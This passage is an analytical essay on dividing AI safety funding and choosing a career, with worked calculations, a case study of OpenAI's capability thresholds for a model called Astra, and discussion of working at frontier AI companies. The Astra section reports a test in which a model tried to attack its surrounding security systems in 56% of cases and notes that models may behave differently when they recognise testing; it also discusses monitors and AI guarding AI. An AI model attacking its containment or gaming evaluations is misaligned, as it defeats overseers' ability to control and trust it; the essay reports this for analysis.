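| Improve the list | Research can become a reason to postpone action |

Pandemic defence comes closest to passing Todd's test. Better masks and cleaner air also protect people from natural diseases, and they are useful whether AI arrives soon or late. They would also reduce one of the dangers that McAleese lists as a drawback of delaying superintelligence, so they make a slowdown safer without requiring anyone to support one.

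The slowdown item is more robust than a demand for an immediate pause. Todd doubts that a complete and indefinite pause is feasible, or even desirable, but thinks that an extra year when AI begins to improve itself could greatly reduce the risks. He says it would be even better to spread that transition over ten years instead of the 3 to 12 months it might take by default. For now he recommends working out how countries could verify a slowdown and building support for one that includes China. Someone who opposes slowing down could still back the research on verification, though perhaps not the effort to build support.

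The balance of power is a much more contentious item. Todd suggests that Britain, Japan and other middle powers build up their computing power, and perhaps a leading AI company, so that they can vet American models and press for better safety. He also wants a treaty under which countries share the benefits of AI and agree not to rush ahead. Another leading company could give its government a stronger voice in negotiating that treaty, or it could become one more competitor that has to follow the treaty's terms. People who think a single careful project would be safest will disagree with this item altogether.

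Protecting models from theft can concentrate power in the companies that own them. If nobody can steal or freely copy the most powerful models, terrorists can't use them, but ordinary researchers and smaller countries also have to depend on those companies for access. Todd proposes designing models that don't obey any single person and tracking how companies use them internally. That would help, provided somebody outside the companies can check that both are done.

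He found the priorities by looking for agreement among the people he most respects in the field. Their agreement is limited evidence that the priorities are robust, because they probably share many assumptions, including that AI could soon become extremely dangerous. Someone who expects slow progress might support pandemic defences and better security but see little use in an off-switch. The board could test the list by asking a few such sceptics which items they would fund, and supporters of rapid AI development which ones they would try to stop.

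The wording of the items also hides disagreements. Almost everyone can support "alignment research", but a grant pays for a particular experiment, and the board has to decide whether to publish the results. The board should therefore check each proposal for harm, even when it falls under a priority that everyone accepts.

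## Dividing an organisation's resources

Once the board has rejected the proposals most likely to backfire, it still has to decide how much money each of the others gets. Even the best project is rarely the best use of all $100 million, because at some point an extra dollar does more good elsewhere. The board can find a good split in five steps:

1. List the options and group similar projects into areas.
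2. Estimate how much good extra money would do in each area.
3. Find out what other funders will give.
4. Give each successive million to the area where it adds most, on top of what others give.
5. Set a date for repeating the calculation.

### A worked example

Suppose the three areas are research on controlling AI, outside testing of AI models, and ways to verify an international slowdown. Other funders will give them $60 million, $10 million and nothing. Returns are logarithmic, and the board gives the areas weights of 5, 3 and 2 for the good that each doubling of funding does. If the foundation's grants in millions are *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃, it should maximise

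5 ln(60 + *x*₁) + 3 ln(10 + *x*₂) + 2 ln(*x*₃), where *x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ = 100

and ln is the natural logarithm. The good that an extra million does in an area is proportional to the area's weight divided by its total funding. At the best split this ratio is the same everywhere, since otherwise the board could do better by moving money. The totals must therefore be in the ratio 5:3:2. The foundation and the other funders have $170 million between them.

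| Area | Weight | Best total | Others give | Foundation gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control research | 5 | $85 million | $60 million | $25 million |
| Model testing | 3 | $51 million | $10 million | $41 million |
| Verifying a slowdown | 2 | $34 million | $0 | $34 million |

Control research has the highest weight but gets the smallest grant, because other funders already pay for most of it. A foundation with $50 million or less would give it nothing.

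The formula overrates the first dollar spent on verification because nobody else funds it. 80,000 Hours recommends assuming an existing $1 million in such cases, but this changes each grant by less than $1 million. Checking whether anyone could spend $34 million on verification well is more important. If the area can use only $10 million well, the best split becomes $40 million for control research, $50 million for testing and $10 million for verification.

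The board doesn't need precise weights. If the true weight of control research were 10 instead of 5, the best grant for it would be $53 million, but keeping the original split would be only as bad as losing about $9 million of the budget. Ignoring the other funders and splitting the money 50, 30 and 20 would be as bad as losing about $8 million. Rounding the best split to 30, 40 and 30 would be as bad as losing less than half a million.

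### When other funders respond

The calculation so far assumes that other funders give the same amounts whatever the foundation does. Suppose instead that for every dollar the foundation gives to control research, other funders move 50 cents of their own control funding to something unrelated. Or suppose they add 50 cents to every dollar it gives to testing.

| How others respond | Control research | Model testing | Verification |
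|---|---|---|---|
| No response | $25 million | $41 million | $34 million |
| Withdraw 50 cents per dollar from control research | $0 | $56 million | $44 million |
| Add 50 cents per dollar to testing | $23.3 million | $43.3 million | $33.3 million |

The withdrawal leads the foundation to budget nothing for control research. Matching money hardly changes the split, because it lets each dollar for testing fund more work but also uses up the best testing projects sooner.

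If the other funders share the board's weights and move their money between the three areas, the foundation's split may not affect the totals. The foundation could give $85 million to control research and $15 million to testing, and the others would put their $70 million into the areas left short. In that case the board should fund the projects it is best at judging. But funders who each expect the others to pay may all hold back, so they should share their plans before anyone commits.

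The review date should depend on how soon the inputs might change. If other funders doubled their spending on control research to $120 million, the foundation's best grant there would fall to zero. The board could therefore pay for testing and verification first and leave control research until a review in six months. Waiting longer would be unwise because the field's funding has just tripled in a year.

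### What the largest funders prioritise

Coefficient Giving expects to provide more than half of the money from AI safety funders this year, so its plans most affect what the foundation should subtract. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (March 2026) describes a diversified approach to AI, in which the funder supports work that seems good across many possible futures because it has no single theory of how to make AI go well. Coefficient Giving has generally tried to equalise the good an extra dollar does within its causes and sometimes between them, as in the worked example. It also warned that its AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026, because it would prioritise long-term growth if it had to choose.

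Coefficient Giving expects to commit more than $1 billion this year to technical safety, security and developing the field, up from $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It committed $352 million in August alone. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation.

The funder gives two main reasons for the urgency. Transformative AI may arrive within a few years, and the funder expects a wave of new donors, whose money will do more good if there are already organisations able to use it. The funder still thinks most of its work is worth doing if transformative AI takes longer to arrive. One team plans specifically for early arrival, while the others work on particular topics and hedge across different arrival dates.

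Other funders have narrower aims, according to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, focuses on biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effects on young people. Macroscopic funds work on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AIs. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributes money from the entrepreneur Jaan Tallinn, whose priorities include speed limits on AI development, liability laws and off-switches.

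These priorities help the board predict which projects will get money without it. For instance, the OpenAI Foundation may pay for model safety, but its stake in OpenAI gives it little reason to fund that company's toughest critics. Coefficient Giving says it will keep rejecting good proposals to concentrate on its most important bets. It is also short of staff. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* explains that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually go unspent for another year. The board could ask Coefficient's staff which promising proposals they had no time to investigate.

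To move faster, Coefficient Giving now usually requires approval from only one person besides the grant's main investigator. Twelve days after the first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute that encourages mathematicians to work on AI safety. Speed is valuable if advanced AI is close, but fewer people now have a chance to notice that a grant could do harm.

### Spending now or later

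Money that the board saves can earn interest, but other funders may take the best opportunities in the meantime, or AI may arrive first. Suppose savings grow by a rate *r* each year for *t* years, other funding for the area rises from *R*₀ to *R*₁, and there is a probability *p* that the work comes too late. With logarithmic returns, and for a small grant, a dollar saved is worth

(1 + *r*)^*t* × (*R*₀/*R*₁) × (1 − *p*)

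times as much as a dollar spent now. If the board waits two years at 7% interest, other funding doubles and *p* is 20%, this comes to 1.07² × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.46. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the later opportunities are, for other reasons, more than about 2.2 times as good.

An organisation could also have reason to wait if it expects to learn which project works. Suppose one of two research methods will produce 4 units of good and the other nothing, and nobody knows which. Funding either one now is worth 2 units on average. If the board would know the answer in two years, and a grant made then would do 0.46 times as much good as the same grant now, waiting is worth 0.46 × 4 = 1.8 units, slightly less than funding now. But if other funding stayed level, waiting would be worth about 3.7 units, so the board should wait. Cheap AI research labour could also make later opportunities several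 times better, which is why Todd recommends keeping a reserve.

Spending now can also create the opportunities that later donors will need. In 2019 Coefficient Giving gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows. According to Coefficient, MATS now runs several groups a year of around 100 people each, and reports that over 80% of its former participants work full-time in AI safety and security. Coefficient chose a success as its example, but growth like this takes years, and money that arrives later can't speed it up much.

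### Uncertainty about values

Diminishing returns justify spreading money even if the board knows exactly what it values. Uncertainty about values is a separate reason. Suppose the board gives a 60% chance to a view on which only people alive today count, and 40% to one on which future generations count equally. An AI grant is worth 1 unit on the first view and 1,000 on the second, while vaccination is worth 3 units on both. The AI grant's expected value is

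(0.6 × 1) + (0.4 × 1,000) = 400.6 units,

against 3 for vaccination. The AI grant would win even if the board gave the second view only a 1% chance. The view with the largest numbers dominates the decision, although it isn't clear that a unit of good means the same thing on both.

Worldview diversification avoids this by giving each plausible set of values its own budget. The board might put $60 million into what is best for people alive today and $40 million into what is best for the long-term future, then look for the highest returns within each budget. In a late 2025 newsletter for Coefficient, Jeremy Klemin included worldview diversification among the concepts essential to the funder's grantmaking.

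Some moral views don't add up benefits across people. Rethink Priorities considers one of them, contractualism, the view that people should act in ways they can justify to each person affected. It argues that contractualism favours the most reliable global health programmes over reducing existential risk, even if reducing the risk has a higher expected value. An organisation that accepts contractualism would therefore fund those programmes first, even if it raised its estimate of the number of future people.

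A practical objection is that nobody knows how large each budget should be. Making each budget proportional to the board's confidence in that view is simple, but it gives a view the same share whether its best projects are excellent or mediocre. Separate budgets can also miss projects that are worth funding jointly. Suppose that, on each of two views, cleaner indoor air would do 80% as much good as the best use of the same money. Someone managing either budget alone would reject it, but if the two budgets split the cost, each view would get 80% of the good for half the money.

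An organisation that divides its budget between different values doesn't have to assign each value a separate set of problems. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes a $10–30 million Coefficient programme for research on how transformative AI would affect health, jobs and policy in poorer countries. Someone who cares only about people alive today could support that research as readily as malaria drugs.

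### Models that compare causes

Rethink Priorities built a cross-cause model to compare work on existential risk, global health and animal welfare. Users enter a range for each uncertain number instead of a single guess, and the model calculates the resulting range of cost-effectiveness. *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk* (Clatterbuck, 2024), a talk that draws on the same research programme, lists the main inputs for a project to reduce existential risk: the chance that it has any effect, the chance that the effect is good, the size of the possible benefit and harm, the value of the future, and the cost.

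One scenario in the talk gives a project a 20% chance of having an effect and, if it does, a 55% chance that the effect is good. Suppose it would cut the risk by 10 basis points per billion dollars if it went well (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point) and raise it by half as much if it went badly. The expected reduction is

0.2 × [(0.55 × 10) − (0.45 × 5)] = 0.65 basis points per billion dollars.

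Changing one guess about failure, so that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, would cut the project's estimated value by more than two-thirds, to 0.2.

Rethink Priorities compared the cost-effectiveness of different projects, counting only effects over the next 120 to 180 years. It found that projects cutting existential risk by less than about 0.015 percentage points per billion dollars were roughly as cost-effective as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes bed nets. Projects that cut the risk by much more per dollar were 10 to 50 times as cost-effective. Using its own estimates of animal welfare, Rethink Priorities also found that campaigns to free hens from cages were at least as cost-effective as existential-risk work in every scenario it considered plausible.

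Clatterbuck reports that researchers usually expect an effective project to reduce risk by between 0.1 and 10 basis points per billion dollars. The board's $10 million safety test has an expected reduction of 0.002 percentage points, which is equivalent to 20 basis points per billion. That is double the top of the range and suggests that the board's guess of a 2% chance of success is too high, though a small grant can reduce risk more per dollar than a billion-dollar programme.

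Over longer periods, the results depend overwhelmingly on assumptions about the future. If risk falls sharply after a dangerous period and the value created in each period grows with the cube of time, the future is worth 110 million times as much as it would be with constant risk and value. No survey can settle which assumptions are right. The model is more useful for showing people which assumption they disagree about than for producing a ranking.

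After comparing causes, an organisation can use a portfolio tool to divide its budget between them. The tool combines the comparison with the amount available, how fast returns diminish in each cause and the user's attitude to risk, and returns a split. Rethink Priorities offers tools of this kind, including one that represents moral views as members of a parliament that decides how to spend the money. The board should run such a tool several times with different inputs and treat a grant that appears in most of the results as safer than one that appears in only one.

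### Successive defences

Some problems have several lines of defence, and this gives the board another reason to spread its money. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, distinguish three. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and recover. If *c*, *g* and *e* are the chances that each defence fails, given that the earlier ones have failed, the probability of extinction is

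*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*.

Suppose prevention has a 10% chance of failing, response 20% and resilience 50%. Extinction happens only if all three fail, so its chance is 1%, and halving any one of the failure rates cuts it to 0.5%. Reducing the failure rate of prevention from 10% to 5% is therefore worth as much as reducing that of resilience from 50% to 25%, and an organisation should ask which rate it could halve most cheaply. Once it has paid for the easy improvements in one defence, another usually becomes the better investment, so a large budget should normally cover all three. A small budget may run out before the easy improvements in the first defence are finished.

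Some defences are hardly worth strengthening. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, which would almost certainly cause a global catastrophe if it hit, so money should go on deflecting it or storing food. Against an AI that tries to kill everyone, resilience may be the weakest defence, because the AI could anticipate the survivors' plans. A remote shelter offers more protection from a virus than from an intelligent enemy. Prevention also deserves extra weight if smaller disasters matter, because the other defences only work once harm has begun.

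The 1% figure is far too low if the defences tend to fail together and the board has measured each one separately. Suppose there is a 5% chance of an event, such as a major war, that disables all three, and that they otherwise fail independently, at rates that keep their overall failure rates at 10%, 20% and 50%. The chance of extinction is then about 5.4%. Halving the rate at which response fails when the event doesn't happen reduces this only to 5.2%, while halving the chance of the event reduces it to 2.9%.

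The formula is still correct, because *g* and *e* are conditional on earlier failures. In this example they are 58% and 93%, and the mistake is to use the failure rates from normal conditions, 20% and 50%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave interactions between defences out of their calculation, but they recommend reducing underlying risk factors that weaken several defences at once. They mention the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two planes collided on a runway. Traffic had been diverted to their airport after a terrorist attack at another one, and the extra planes blocked the usual taxi routes.

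AI companies have a similar weakness if they use AI to guard AI. OpenAI relies on monitoring, alignment and security measures, and expects models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. If a model and the one guarding it come from the same training process, one flaw could make both fail. The foundation might reduce the overall risk more by paying for an independent monitor than by improving an existing one.

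### What governments should spend

A government can divide its budget with the cost-benefit analysis it already uses for road safety. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply this method to nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They use Ord's estimates of the three risks to calculate a 17% chance of such a catastrophe in the next century and about a 1.85% chance in the next decade.

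They propose a set of measures for the United States that would cost less than $400 billion over ten years. It includes better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new viruses, arms control and AI safety research. They think it would lower the risk this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Because a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of the population, each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 points. The rest is arithmetic:

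- 0.055% × 330 million people = 181,500 American lives saved in expectation
- 181,500 × $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses = $1.27 trillion
- $1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰, to discount by 7% a year for a decade = $646 billion

The benefit is more than one and a half times the cost, even though the calculation ignores everyone outside the United States. About $517 billion of the benefit goes to Americans alive today. Shulman and Thornley consider 0.5 points a better estimate of the reduction, which makes the benefit more than five times the cost. If the calculation also uses the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

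The weakest number is the reduction in risk. Shulman and Thornley defend it by saying the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every 1,000 worlds that fit our evidence. They call this a low bar but give no detailed evidence for it. The whole package fails the test if the true figure is below about 0.06 percentage points. They also acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative, that experts disagree about how well the nuclear measures would work, and that the risk may be lower this decade than later. Their calculation doesn't allow for measures that backfire.

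The argument is strongest for pandemic measures, which account for about $300 billion of the $320 billion in itemised costs. By one estimate, COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, so cutting the annual chance of a similar pandemic by 0.2 percentage points would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the proposed measures cost. This calculation doesn't require guessing the probability of an unprecedented event.

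Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety, which would be worth spending if it lowered the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points. At 0.001 percentage points per billion dollars, the bottom of the range that Clatterbuck cites, $10 billion would lower the risk by more than six times as much. The same work would look like poor value beside malaria charities, which can save a life for a few thousand dollars, whereas the American government is willing to pay millions. Someone who doubts that AI safety is a good use of charitable money could therefore still support public spending on it.

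Shulman and Thornley argue that even someone who gives great weight to future generations shouldn't push for a budget far larger than this one, because voters wouldn't accept extreme sacrifices and spending beyond the cost-benefit level would achieve little more. For example, an engineered virus might have a 10% chance of infecting more than 1,000 people and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The total risk is then 1%. Safer laboratories could halve the first chance, and wastewater monitoring could halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a percentage point of risk, but adding the other removes only another quarter of a point.

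Shulman and Thornley make an exception for goods that mainly help future people, such as refuges in which survivors could rebuild civilisation. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year for these, the government could justify spending $1.65 billion a year. The claim that cheap opportunities remain is now weaker for AI, because Shulman and Thornley put spending on catastrophic AI risk at under $100 million a year, and private funders alone now expect to give many times that.

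### Commitments that depend on danger

AI companies divide staff and computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. They can promise to change that division when a model reaches a stated level of danger. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, requires stronger safeguards during development if a model has "Critical" cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says a model has these capabilities if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

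On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the critical level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as its framework required.

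Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the restrictions in more detail. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, and many Astra tasks remained paused until they could move to more secure systems. If monitoring flagged a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff had 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm. Otherwise, they were expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered.

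OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September it concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release, with tighter limits on access to the most advanced cyber capabilities.

The commitment therefore changed OpenAI's behaviour before anyone had proved that Astra was dangerous. But it caused only part of the slowdown, since OpenAI attributes the two-week pause to the Hugging Face break-in. The company also set the threshold, ran the tests and decided when its safeguards were sufficient. The restart came three weeks after the first warning, and outsiders can't tell whether the engineers worked quickly or the standard was too easy to meet.

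The tests were imperfect. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that the model had already seen material from the benchmark. It built a new version from 20 recently disclosed flaws, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Another test was designed to tempt models into attacking the surrounding security systems instead of doing their task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of cases, and Astra never did. This is reassuring, but a model that passes 100 independent tests could still misbehave about 3% of the time, or more often if it recognises that it is being tested.

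A trigger can cope with unreliable tests if uncertainty counts as a reason for caution. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. The test catches 80% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous is still

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 5.3%.

Suppose restricting a model loses 1 unit of benefit but would prevent 50 units of harm if the model is dangerous. The restrictions are worthwhile whenever the chance of danger exceeds 2%, and if it is still above 2% after the model passes its tests, the company should keep them. A rule that requires restrictions only when tests prove danger would lift them, and would also reward a company for testing badly. OpenAI's "cannot rule out" standard avoids both mistakes but delays some safe models.

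Companies have a reason to weaken the rule when following it starts to harm them, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. If a company has published its threshold, outsiders can at least see the change.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It puts the burden of proof on the developer. Regulators of nuclear power and other hazardous industries already rely on safety cases, and OpenAI made a proposal about them in September. In a safety case for Astra, the developer would have to explain why the tests are believable and what would happen if they were wrong, whereas a threshold only requires someone to judge whether a model is above or below it. But a company can write a persuasive case from weak evidence, so someone without a stake in the release should have the power to reject it. The foundation could use its $41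 million testing budget to pay for reviewers with the expertise to do this.

Companies can also make incidents a trigger for pausing. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, and it needed no benchmark to justify that. A company could commit to stopping after any serious escape and restarting only when an outside investigator agrees. This would still work when the tests fail, though only after some harm may already have happened.

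## Choosing an individual contribution

The foundation can spread its money over several kinds of work, but the engineer has only her own working hours. What she achieves will depend heavily on personal fit, meaning how well she would do a particular job compared with other people who might do it, and whether she could keep it up for years. She won't learn much about her fit by reading about the field, so she has to try some of the work.

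### The options and the evidence for each

Todd suggests finding a job at an organisation that works on one of his priorities, and points out that these organisations need managers, lawyers and communications staff as well as researchers. He considers the shortage of people in government who understand the technology especially pressing. People who don't want to change jobs can donate, campaign, help others find jobs, or build skills for a later move.

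The engineer can look for different signs of a good fit in each case. The times below are rough guesses.

| Option | Evidence of a good fit | When it might arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Technical research | She reproduces a published result, and a researcher gives her a harder problem | 2–6 weeks, or about a year for original work |
| Policy work | An official uses her briefing or asks for another | 1–3 months |
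| Supporting role | She finishes a trial task that was holding up a team | 2–4 weeks |
| Giving | She can afford it comfortably, and the projects she picks do what they promised | A few months for her budget, 1–2 years for the projects |
| Campaigning | People she contacts write to a politician or come to a meeting | 1–3 months |
| Building skills | Employers want the skill, and she is clearly getting better at it | 3–6 months |
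| Staying put | Her savings, donations or influence keep growing | 1 year |

Technical research and supporting roles give the quickest answers, so she should usually test those before anything that takes a year to judge.

Her work would probably add more than her money. Giving $20,000 a year would add about 0.001% to the $1.85 billion that AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Joining the field's roughly 2,000 workers would add 0.05%, or almost 50 times as much. This comparison is crude, because much of the $1.85 billion pays for those workers. A small donor can also do unusually well by funding someone whose work she knows but whom the large funders have not had time to investigate.

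### Replaceability

Suppose a safety organisation offers the engineer a job in which she would produce 10 units of good a year. The next-best candidate would produce 8 in the same job. She now produces 4, perhaps by donating from a higher salary, and would give those up if she took the job. The other candidate would then produce 3 somewhere else.

| | Engineer | Other candidate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
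| She takes the job | 10 | 3 | 13 |
| She declines it | 4 | 8 | 12 |

Her move therefore adds 1 unit, not 10. In general,

net gain = (her output − his output in the same job) + (his output elsewhere − what she gives up)

= (10 − 8) + (3 − 4) = 1.

The 3 units should account for further job changes. If the other candidate takes a job that a third person would have done nearly as well, he adds less than he produces.

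The result is sensitive to small errors. If the engineer would produce 9 units instead of 10, the gain disappears, and if she would produce 11, it doubles. A 10% error in the other candidate's 8 units changes the result by 0.8, while a 10% error in the 3 or the 4 changes it by only 0.3 or 0.4. She should therefore concentrate on estimating how much better she would be than the next candidate. The employer knows more about this than she does, so she can ask how close the decision was.

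But the employer knows little about what she would give up. It would prefer her to the other candidate even if she were giving up 6 units, in which case the move would make things worse by 1 unit.

A shortage of candidates can change the answer completely. If the job would otherwise stay empty, nobody is displaced and she adds 10 − 4 = 6 units. If there is a probability *s* that it would stay empty, the expected gain is

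(1 − *s*) × 1 + *s* × 6 = 1 + 5*s*,

which is 3.5 units if *s* is 50%. A weak runner-up has a similar effect. If he would produce 5 units in the job instead of 8, she adds 4.

Such a shortage is plausible in AI safety, because funding has more than tripled in a year while the number of workers has grown much more slowly. But the shortage probably varies a lot between jobs. A junior research post may attract many good applicants, while a team that needs someone to run its computing systems may find nobody. The engineer can ask how long the job has been open and whether the organisation would hire two good people if it found them.

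People also use replaceability to excuse harmful work, since someone else would do it anyway. 80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) calls this a weak argument. A job offer is evidence that the employer expects you to do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work does harm. If the engineer would do 10 units of harm and the other candidate 8, and everything else stays the same, her move makes the world worse by 3 units:

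(−10 + 8) + (3 − 4) = −3.

80,000 Hours also thinks that replaceability is usually too hard to model to be an important factor. That slightly overstates the difficulty, because an applicant can often learn whether a job would stay empty. But a calculated gain of 1 unit is well within the margin of error, so it isn't a good enough reason for the engineer to leave a job she likes.

### Shared credit

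Useful work usually needs more than one person. Suppose a researcher has an idea for a safety test worth 10 units, and an engineer can build it. Neither can produce the test alone, so each has a counterfactual impact of 10. These impacts add up to 20, twice what the test is worth.

Shapley values, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, divide the credit so that the shares add up to the total. Imagine that people join the project one at a time, and credit each person with what their arrival adds. If the researcher joins first, he adds nothing and the engineer adds 10. If she joins first, he adds the 10. Averaging over both orders gives each of them

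(0 + 10)/2 = 5.

Counterfactual impact helps an engineer decide whether to take part, provided everyone else will carry on as planned. Shapley values divide credit for a joint result, so a foundation can use them to compare the people it funds without counting one success twice.

Using the wrong measure can lead to a bad decision. Suppose each of them would have to give up other work worth 6 units to do the test. If the researcher has already done his part, the engineer should join, because she would give up 6 to gain 10. If she relied on her Shapley value of 5, she would wrongly stay out. If neither has started, they should both do something else, because together they would give up 12 to gain 10. Each might miss this if they looked only at their counterfactual impact of 10.

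Counterfactual impact can also make a valuable group look useless. If any two of three engineers could build the test and all three are working on it, any one of them could leave without affecting the result. Each has a counterfactual impact of zero and a Shapley value of 3.3. One of them should probably find another project, but they have to agree on who goes, because if all three leave on the grounds that their counterfactual impact is zero, nobody builds the test.

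### Whether to work at a frontier AI company

The engineer may get her best-paid and most influential offer from a company that develops the most capable AI models. 80,000 Hours thinks some safety, security and policy jobs at these companies are among the best available for reducing risk, and that they can do good even if the company as a whole makes AI more dangerous. Employees have better models, more computing power and closer contact with decision-makers. They also learn quickly and meet others who will shape the technology. Their work may influence other companies too. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy, for example, seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks.

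Most jobs at these companies, such as training larger models, selling products or raising money, mainly help the company move faster, which leaves everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours advises people against taking such jobs unless they have great trust in the company's leaders. Safety research can speed up AI too. Training models on human feedback made them easier to control, but it also made them more useful and so arguably accelerated the field. A company can also point to its respected safety researchers when it asks regulators to trust it, whether or not its managers follow their advice.

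Jacob Coxon brought this dispute to a large audience when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He had spent three years researching how to train models, mostly at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He said that OpenAI's staff had not deeply absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but believed they had to win the race because no rival would be as responsible (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

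Two senior colleagues agreed with much of this and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team and was speaking for himself, said researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". Nolan reports that Marks blamed the companies' decision to keep building on commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors. People who broadly agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to work at Anthropic.

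Coxon's resignation is good evidence that he was sincere, because he left after four months, before any of his shares vested. It is weaker evidence of misconduct by Anthropic. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat its competitors, but worried about what it might do as the pressure grew.

Alex Turner's experience at Google DeepMind shows how little influence insiders sometimes have. He objected that a deal with the Pentagon lacked binding limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. He got more than 250 employees to sign a petition and sent the leadership a 25-page alternative. He didn't get those limits, and announced in July that he was leaving (NDTV's *OpenAI Has Been Very Bad For The World*). Google says it still opposes both domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons that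 lack appropriate human oversight, but Turner replies that those commitments aren't binding.

Insiders sometimes succeed. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* reports that OpenAI employees who raised concerns about the company's political activities got meaningful clarifications and commitments. It also lists people who became influential after they left. Jade Leung, who led OpenAI's governance work, is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project. Because these are selected successes, they don't show how likely a new employee is to have similar influence.

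A resignation can also draw public attention to AI risk. Coxon's post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that attention to AI risk surged in the following days. Calls for a slowdown from the heads of AI companies also contributed. It would be foolish to join a company just to resign from it, since most people who leave get no such audience and will have helped the company in the meantime.

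One Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote in an online discussion that he thinks his job reduces AI risk overall, but that there is about a 25% chance it is a horrible mistake. If he is right about the odds, the job is worth doing only if the harm if it is a mistake is less than three times the benefit if it isn't (0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3). Someone who thinks the harm could be ten times the benefit would have reason to leave at the same odds.

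Good intentions may not last. By default, people who go into AI to help end up working mainly on making it more capable, according to thezvi's *AI*, an older essay of advice for readers worried about AI. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies steering applicants for safety jobs towards other roles, and it recommends keeping friends outside the company, watching for changes to the job, and staying financially and psychologically ready to quit. Until 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, so the engineer should read the contract carefully.

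She could reasonably accept a safety or security job at a company she has reason to trust, but should decline one that mainly makes models more capable. Before she starts, she should write down what would make her leave, such as a transfer to capability research or a release that breaks the company's published safety rules. Deciding this will be harder once her income and friendships depend on staying. She should also compare the offer with jobs outside AI companies, such as those at METR, the AI Security Institute or a university, which may give her less access to the best models but more freedom to criticise.

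### What campaigning has achieved

The engineer could campaign without leaving her job. One person is unlikely to be decisive, so she needs an audience that is open to persuasion and able to act.

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has focused on members of parliament. A team of three persuaded more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties to publicly support AI safety measures. They did this by talking about extinction, the message that performs worst in public surveys. Politicians may respond differently because they get a longer explanation and can ask questions. This is an impressive result for three people, but signing a statement is easy for a politician, and some might have done so anyway. Britain's AI bill was also still stalled in mid-2026.

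The wider public's level of concern is harder to judge. Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025) reports a survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe, in which 60% worried about AI replacing human relationships and 57% about mass unemployment. People who wanted more regulation outnumbered those satisfied with current rules by three to one. But respondents ranked AI below war, climate change and unemployment as a problem, according to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, which draws on the same survey.

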